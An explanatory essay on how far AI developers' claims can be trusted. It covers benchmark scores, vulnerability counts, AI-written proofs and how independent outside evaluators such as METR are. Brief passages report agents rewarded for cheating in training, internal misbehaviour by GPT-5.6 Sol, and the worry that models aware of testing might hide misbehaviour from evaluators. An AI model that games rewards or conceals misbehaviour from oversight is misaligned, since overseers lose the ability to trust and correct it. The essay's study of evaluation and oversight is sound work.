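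When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. With about 30 correct answers and 63 missing, its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The answers o3 returned first were more often correct, and weaker models also tended to fail the tasks it didn't return. ARC Prize therefore left the 82% off its leaderboard. Ignoring the missing answers would have made the released model appear to match the preview.

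The drop of more than 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 makes it plausible that the change in model and compute caused much of the 15-point gap on FrontierMath. The comparison isn't exact, because the preview had been trained on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to give each system an Elo score, a rating originally used for chess players. A system that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

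In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its Elo score of 1417, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". Meta had released a different version to the public. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported the second place without qualification, then added a correction when he realised he had missed this detail in the announcement.

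LMArena didn't forbid custom versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". LMArena still said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It promised to test the public version, changed its policies and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that readers could see what people had voted for, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025).

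The public version came 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A small loss of points can move a model down many places on a crowded leaderboard, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd doesn't show how far apart the scores were. Still, the public version ranked below several models that were already months old.

The length and formatting of its answers explain some of the experimental version's success. LMArena can adjust its scores for both, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that doing so dropped the experimental version from second to fifth.

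Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was about to start his own company. He therefore had less reason to protect Meta, and perhaps some reason to criticise it. Meta's own documentation supports his claim, at least for LMArena.

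Meta's strongest denial was of a different accusation, that it had "trained on test sets". Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, wrote that this was "simply not true", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He and LeCun could both be right, because a company can pick a different version of its model for each test without training any version on the answers.

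Al-Dahle said that early problems with the public implementations caused the uneven quality users noticed. This is plausible, since Epoch AI found that hosting companies have more trouble with new open models. But it doesn't explain why Meta's advertised score came from a version it hadn't released.

### How choosing among versions raises a score

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model and tests each one on conversation, programming and mathematics:

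| | Conversation | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 50% | 55% | 62% |
| Version B | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Version C | 65% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Best score on each test | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |

If the developer releases version C but publishes the bottom row, every published score is real, but no version has an average above 65%. An outsider who reruns only the mathematics test on version C will get 75%, confirming the developer's figure, and won't see the problem unless they also rerun one of the other tests.

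A developer can also report a higher score by testing several equally good versions and choosing the one that scores best. If ten such versions each get a score with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, because it is the luckiest. A re-run would usually remove this advantage, since the chosen version is unlikely to be as lucky again.

### Eight scores on GPQA-Diamond

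The strongest evidence in favour of developers' scores comes from Epoch AI, which compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
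| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared its own scores with seven that developers had reported and one that a third party had reported for Mistral. Mistral hadn't published a score of its own but had endorsed the third party's. The seven self-reported scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

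The developer's score was higher in six of those seven cases. Developers may overstate their scores slightly, or they may know better than outsiders how to run their own models. It could also be luck, since seven coin tosses give six or more heads about 6% of the time.

Epoch AI's comparison can't detect small exaggerations, because a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high, depending on the model, before the difference counted as significant. Those margins are mostly due to the small number of questions. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same benchmark, so an easy or hard set of questions would have affected both scores. Comparing the answers question by question would therefore be a more sensitive test.

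The agreement may also come partly from how re-runs are checked. Epoch AI says that people who run benchmarks through outside hosting companies often try to reproduce known scores to check whether their setup works. If they look for bugs when their score is lower than the developer's but stop when the two match, they will correct errors in only one direction. It isn't clear whether this affected any of the eight.

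Even if the scores matched perfectly on GPQA-Diamond, that would be weak evidence that they match on other tests, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and leaves the evaluator far fewer decisions than a test of agents does. Epoch AI also chose only one model per developer, the best of those it had tested itself, so the eight models aren't a random sample.

Maverick passed this check even though its advertised LMArena score came from another version of the model, so confirming one score in an announcement doesn't confirm the others.

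In a more recent comparison, on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's score for Fable 5 is only half a point above the maintainers' score. The small gap is reassuring, but this is only one comparison, and benchmark maintainers sometimes list scores that developers submitted instead of running the test themselves.

### Should readers ignore developers' scores?

Developers benefit from high scores, which bring in customers and investors, and they can choose which results to publish. This usually makes their self-reported scores less reliable but still informative. If a developer's scores on some test tend to be up to 5 points too high, a published 85% still suggests a true score of 80 to 85%. Some readers disregard self-reported scores altogether, but they lose this information, and many models have no other score.

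Two of the most misleading scores above came from independent measurements. ARC Prize measured o3-preview's 76%, and LMArena's voters produced Maverick's 1417, but the public received neither of the versions tested. A reader who trusted only independent scores would have accepted both and rejected the seven developer-reported GPQA-Diamond scores that Epoch AI largely confirmed.

Outsiders' scores can also be too low, for example when a hosting company cuts answers short and the evaluator counts them as failures. So when a developer reports 74% and an outsider gets 68%, the outsider isn't necessarily right.

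A developer's own score deserves more suspicion when other people can't easily repeat the test. A developer that exaggerates on GPQA-Diamond risks being caught, because anyone with access to the model can run the same 198 questions. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, so far fewer people could have checked OpenAI's 25.2%. There is more reason to discount such a score if the developer also had many versions, harnesses or budgets to choose from.

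A developer's statement can also be more believable when the developer has nothing to gain from making it. OpenAI reported that its training had rewarded agents for cheating, and Meta disclosed that its high LMArena score came from an experimental version. Meta's disclosure was the only detail that showed what was wrong with the score, and anyone who ignored the company's account of its own test would have missed it.

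## Confirming reported software vulnerabilities and mathematical proofs

An outsider can rerun GPQA-Diamond because its questions and answers are fixed. But when a developer announces that its model has found a thousand flaws in other people's software or proved a new theorem, there is no answer key, and rerunning the model would mostly produce more claims. Someone has to check each flaw and proof, so the number of confirmed results depends on how many have been checked so far.

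### From a candidate to a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or take control of a computer. A model that searches code for vulnerabilities produces a list of possible flaws, called candidates. A person then tries to reproduce each one by making the program misbehave as described in the model's output. If that works, someone reports the flaw to the program's maintainers, who may accept the report, reject it or never reply. Maintainers who accept it still have to write and release a fix, which protects users only once they install it.

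Suppose a security team runs a model on a collection of open-source programs and gets these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 1,000 |
| Candidates that people tried to reproduce | 250 |
| Flaws reproduced and reported | 200 |
| Reports that maintainers accepted | 120 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 40 |

The team could truthfully report 1,000 possible vulnerabilities, 200 reproduced ones or 40 fixed ones. It could also say that 80% of the 250 candidates it checked were real. If it had picked those 250 at random, about 800 of the 1,000 would probably be real. But teams often start with the candidates that look most serious, which may be real more or less often than the rest. Without random selection, the true number could be anywhere from 200 to 950.

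The 40 fixes are the strongest evidence of real flaws, because the people who know the code best made them. But there are probably far more than 40 real flaws, since fixes take time and maintainers leave some flaws unfixed.

### Mythos Preview's vulnerability counts

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reports reviewed by people. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of those reports. Outsiders could check very little, because Anthropic was withholding details of unpatched flaws, which made up over 99% of those found.

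Anthropic has published running totals since then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November on its public dashboard:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
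| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's headline figure is the 5,087 vulnerabilities it has disclosed. Outside security firms reviewed 1,862 of these before disclosure. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate may not hold for the unreviewed reports.

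The share of reviewed candidates found to be real may not hold for the 31,590 that the firms haven't reviewed. If it did, nearly 36,000 of all the candidates would be real. But Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample. "Real" is also defined broadly here, to include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

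A flaw can also be real but less serious than the model rated it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. They confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical, which is 62.4% of those assessed and 69% of the real flaws.

Agreement had been much higher in April, at 90%. With a sample of 198, that figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference, and the early reports probably differed from the later ones. Anthropic used the newer rate to estimate that the 6,202 candidates included nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This estimate is more cautious than quoting all 6,202, but it assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

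The 23,019 candidates came from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 projects, an average of at most 23 per project. Help Net Security writes that they came from 281 open-source projects, which would be about 82 per project. But 281 is the number of projects to which Anthropic had reported vulnerabilities, according to the dashboard text on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In May, the low number of fixes was weak evidence against the findings, because researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw and most of that period remained. Anthropic also said it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them.

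By November, the 90 days no longer explained the low number of fixes. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, 967 of those reports had no known fix more than five months later. Overworked maintainers may be the main reason, but some of the reports may have been wrong or too minor to act on. In September, the security company VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's records. A withdrawn finding may have been a false alarm, but Anthropic could have withdrawn it for another reason.

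The increase in fixes from 97 to 629 also can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, because the November totals cover all of Anthropic's Claude models.

Counting public security notices instead of fixes creates another problem because the same vulnerability can be counted more than once. Anthropic's findings have received 733 identifiers, 230 from CVE, a widely used catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 503 from the code-hosting site GitHub. One finding can have an identifier from each, and one in the operating system FreeBSD has two CVE numbers, so the 733 identifiers cover fewer than 733 vulnerabilities.

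Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the details haven't changed since Anthropic published the hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the finding was right, because Anthropic could also have published a hash for a false alarm.

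### What the reports cost maintainers

Anthropic says that open-source maintainers have been facing a "deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports", and that some asked it to slow down its own reports. If a maintainer needs an hour to examine each of 100 reports, false alarms take up six hours when 94 reports are real and 90 hours when only ten are. In the second case, a tired maintainer may also dismiss some of the real flaws.

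Good reports also create work for maintainers. Anthropic says the high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. An AI developer can produce more candidate bugs by running its model for longer, but volunteer maintainers don't get any more time to deal with them.

Confirming and fixing flaws is faster when the organisation that finds them also owns the code. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is almost three times the 97 fixes then known from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 projects. Mozilla's staff could check and repair their own program without waiting for anyone else, so the higher count doesn't show that the model worked better on Firefox.

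The same update credits the internet company Cloudflare with finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. This figure counts bugs at an earlier stage than Mozilla's much smaller one, and Anthropic doesn't say how many Cloudflare has fixed.

### Three ways to check a proof

The traditional way to confirm a mathematical proof is refereeing, in which experts in the field read the argument and look for a step that doesn't follow. Even experts can miss errors. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that convincing yourself that an AI proof is right is "actually quite a lot of effort".

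Grading a competition is easier because the problems already have known solutions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, each of the six problems is worth seven points, and graders follow an agreed marking scheme. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the 2025 score of one of its models as 35 out of 42, which is gold-medal level. Google DeepMind also reached that level. The competition's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its model's. Those medallists may have been just as strict, but the coordinators had also graded the students, so Google DeepMind's score is easier to compare with the students' scores. Even slightly generous grading matters because a single point can decide a medal.

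In formal verification, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and software checks that each step follows from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and anyone with the files can repeat it.

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. For example, natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A formal theorem about "n − 5" may therefore mean something unexpected when n is less than 5.

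If a theorem's condition is impossible to meet, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including a false one. For example, someone who wants to prove a fact about every number between 3 and 5 might accidentally write "less than 3 and greater than 5", which no number satisfies.

A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, although this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. It helps if someone other than the claimant writes the formal statement before anyone attempts the problem, as with FrontierMath Erdős.

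### First Proof's three batches

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems. Anyone could try them for a week, and nobody formally graded the solutions.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and initially thought that six were probably correct. Within a week, it decided that its solution to problem 2 was wrong, partly because of the organisers' official commentary, and reduced its claim to five. OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they had picked the best of several attempts.

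Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that AI systems had solved about six to eight of the ten problems, Johnson reports. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and couldn't always tell how much a person had helped.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, they report that four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems without human help. The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them. Two or three of the 30 expert referees then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if a referee would trust another mathematician in the field to fix it without having the correction checked.

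Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Seven is the combined result for four systems, since a problem counted if any of them solved it. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system of the same name, which combines several models, solved six. The system submitted nothing for problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. Its developers leave that problem out of their analysis, which changes the result from 6 of 10 to 6 of 9.

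The referees found serious errors in solutions that might have looked convincing to a casual reader. One solution to problem 3 relied on a false claim, to which the referees built a counterexample. The solution cited published papers for this claim, but the claim doesn't seem to appear in them. A solution to problem 1 was an attempt to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that AI systems often worked through the routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest ones, so a reader who spot-checks such a proof could easily overrate it.

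Expert referees don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 solutions to build a benchmark for software that grades proofs. It removed one system's solutions, which contained many errors, and kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed. A high score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the software can judge proofs on which experts disagree.

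In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch, again with ten problems and 30 reviewers. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. Wrong solutions now lost points, which gave systems a reason to withhold doubtful solutions.

First Proof describes ProofCouncil's score of nine as two more than in the second batch, which implies an earlier score of seven, but the developers' paper reports six. Astra solved seven problems correctly out of only ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Each batch also uses new problems, so a higher score might just mean that the batch was easier.

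### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous question is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's agents had proved that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

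One OpenAI model formalised another's proof, but this matters little. Lean checks the finished files the same way whoever wrote them, and OpenAI has made them public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. Experts still have to compare the formal statement with the prize problem. OpenAI says it has proved two of the official versions, called C and D, for a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. If the formal statement accidentally allowed an infinite force, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be much easier to prove and wouldn't answer the prize question.

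Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That is reasonable for the formal theorem, but for the claim in ordinary language only once experts have confirmed that the two match. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence, while leaving room for further scrutiny. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* described the proof as not yet independently verified or accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute. These September reports are compatible because a program can check every step of a proof before any outside mathematician has confirmed what it proves. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

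### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Several manuscripts can concern the same problem, and together they cover 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They also report that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. If both the 63% and the 42% refer to the 372 problems, the counts are:

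| What is counted | Number | Share of 4,000 attempted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered by the manuscripts | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

Some of the 156 may not be among the 234, because a complete Lean proof may establish only a special case. Leech and colleagues describe the model as claiming to solve 372 of the 4,000 problems, but that figure counts partial results as solutions.

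As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the proofs with Lean certificates were only partly confirmed. About 216 of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

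By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) isn't an error rate, because mathematicians had had only four days to read the papers.

According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs. This would be expected if formal checking prevents errors, but three papers are weak evidence of that. If 58% of the papers lacked a Lean proof, three papers withdrawn at random would all lack one about a fifth of the time.

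News reports disagree about whether outside experts have confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely because Engadget also says that mathematicians still need to assess the results, and it describes the group's guidelines as covering how to publish them.

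Experts' enthusiasm for a result doesn't confirm it. One paper claims that a function central to the study of prime numbers has no zeros in a certain region, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". He was describing the result's importance, not saying that anyone had checked the proof.

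First Proof needed 30 experts to referee 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long, to problems that people had already solved. At that rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the collection would take about 555 experts, and more if the papers were longer or the problems unfamiliar.

Even a complete check of the proofs wouldn't show how the model produced them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but according to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs come with their prompts. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

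## How independent an outside evaluator is

Before a developer releases a model, outsiders can check claims about it only if the developer gives them access, so they depend on the company whose work they are checking. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, potential conflicts of interest and a lack of uniform rules.

Launch posts often leave out how much access an outside evaluator had, how long the access lasted, and who could change what the evaluator wrote. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic wrote that it had tested the model thoroughly, "including by outside evaluators like METR". A customer can tell from this that METR had some access, but doesn't learn any of those details.

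### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be independent in one way and dependent in another. It matters who pays, who chooses the questions, what access the evaluator gets and for how long, who sees the raw data, and who may edit or block the report. METR has described its terms for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and for a later investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which thezvi quotes at length:

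| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | None |
| Questions | METR's own tasks and questionnaire | Wide scope, but interviews left out especially sensitive topics |
| Access | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Internal data, results of unreleased models and about 15 interviews |
| Raw data | METR ran the tests itself | Anthropic supplied the data and withheld a few items |
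| Editing | OpenAI had to approve the report | Anthropic could remove non-public information |

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and tokens to run them. It lists 15 model evaluations and did 12 of them in partnership with developers, including its evaluation of Opus 5.5. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. So even an evaluator that refuses money could lose most of its work if developers stopped cooperating.

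An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find funding elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that evaluators need "a viable business model".

Whoever chooses the test questions can change the result without changing any answers. If a model misbehaves on one topic in ten and the developer asks for tests of the other nine, an honest evaluator will report no misbehavior. METR chose its own tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoids this problem but doesn't make the tasks good predictors of the model's behavior elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about situations outside it, and that would be true however independent the evaluator was.

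An evaluator's access determines which explanations of a model's behaviour it can rule out. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who can only give the model tasks can't distinguish good behaviour from well-hidden bad behaviour. METR says that telling the two apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

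### Who can stop a report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had seen confidential information. The two had an informal understanding that the review would only look for such information, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish any parts that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

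Lucas Sato of METR has listed some of what an earlier report on an OpenAI model left out, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He says that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. A list like this helps readers judge how much they are missing, but they still have to take his word that the conclusions were unaffected.

If developers can block reports, the public can be misled even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, five of them unfavourable, and developers block four of those five. The public then sees 16 reports, of which only one, or about 6%, is unfavourable, instead of 25%. To notice the problem, readers would need to know how many evaluations began, just as they need to know how many problems an AI system attempted.

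METR has published unfavourable conclusions about a developer that gave it confidential material. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it disputed parts of Anthropic's reasoning. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

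In May, METR (2026) went further, writing in a review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. This leaves the claim unconfirmed but doesn't refute it. METR's updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reaches the same verdict. Both versions have an appendix explaining how they differ.

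### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR worked on its larger investigation of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the result on 5 November. It wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the increase was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

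METR's overall judgment, as quoted by thezvi, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the estimate from the index, because it reflects METR's doubts about the whole method.

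The method has at least two weaknesses, according to Infobae. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be 1.6 times the normal rate instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work (Amdahl's law).

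METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this. Its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

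AI therefore causes only part of a doubling in the total pace. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.8 by itself. The same share gives 1.24 when the total is 1.3, and 2.6 when the total is 3. If the causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 in the case of a doubling. The split between AI and other causes depends partly on convention, as does the split between a model and its harness.

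In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic described the acceleration of its internal research as "in line with current trends" and said that METR's external testing had produced consistent findings. Later that month, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7.

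These figures don't clearly conflict with METR's. Both 1.5 and 1.7 fall within METR's range, and "in line with current trends" could describe almost any speed if the trend is getting steeper. METR also had newer data. The Indian Express reports that it included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. A system card published on 1 September couldn't have included final results for all three. METR attributes the difference between its 1.9 and the Haiku card's 1.7 to its use of unreleased models.

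Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The conclusions thezvi quotes from the report don't include this. If the threshold were a doubling caused by AI alone, METR's central estimates, at about 1.8, would fall slightly short of it, though its range extends well past it.

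Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said when the report came out that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to the policy.

### Is a conclusion without its evidence still confirmation?

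METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR could still state what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what is driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

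One can argue that METR's conclusion is still a confirmation, because someone other than the claimant examined the data, took no payment and was free to disagree. People accept such confirmations in other fields, for example when an auditor approves a company's accounts without publishing every invoice.

The approval is stronger evidence if the evaluator rarely approves false claims. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the evaluator approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its approval raises that chance to 82%. If the evaluator depended so heavily on the developer that it approved 70% of false claims, its approval would raise the chance to only 56%. METR's criticism in May is some evidence that it doesn't approve everything Anthropic writes.

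The objection is that an evaluator willing to disagree with the developer can still make mistakes, and readers can't find those mistakes without seeing the evidence. METR relied on Anthropic's data and index, and on long discussions with two Anthropic researchers. Since METR's view of the obstacles changed several times, another evaluator with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic also chose what to remove, and the remaining evidence could be one-sided even if the need for secrecy justified every cut.

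The finding would be more believable if it had been unwelcome to Anthropic, but it isn't clear that it was. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports his case.

The objection seems right about the missing evidence, but the report still has value. It is a good reason to believe that Anthropic's internal data show a marked acceleration, because METR examined the data and described its measure. It is a weaker reason to believe that nothing will slow progress in the next year, because Anthropic removed the analysis of the obstacles and METR was unsure. A second evaluator with the same access could strengthen both findings without publishing any secrets. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

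### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois

METR's investigation began before Amodei pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and McCandlish says the two are separate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. But in October, CNBC reported that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and who they would report to.

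Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

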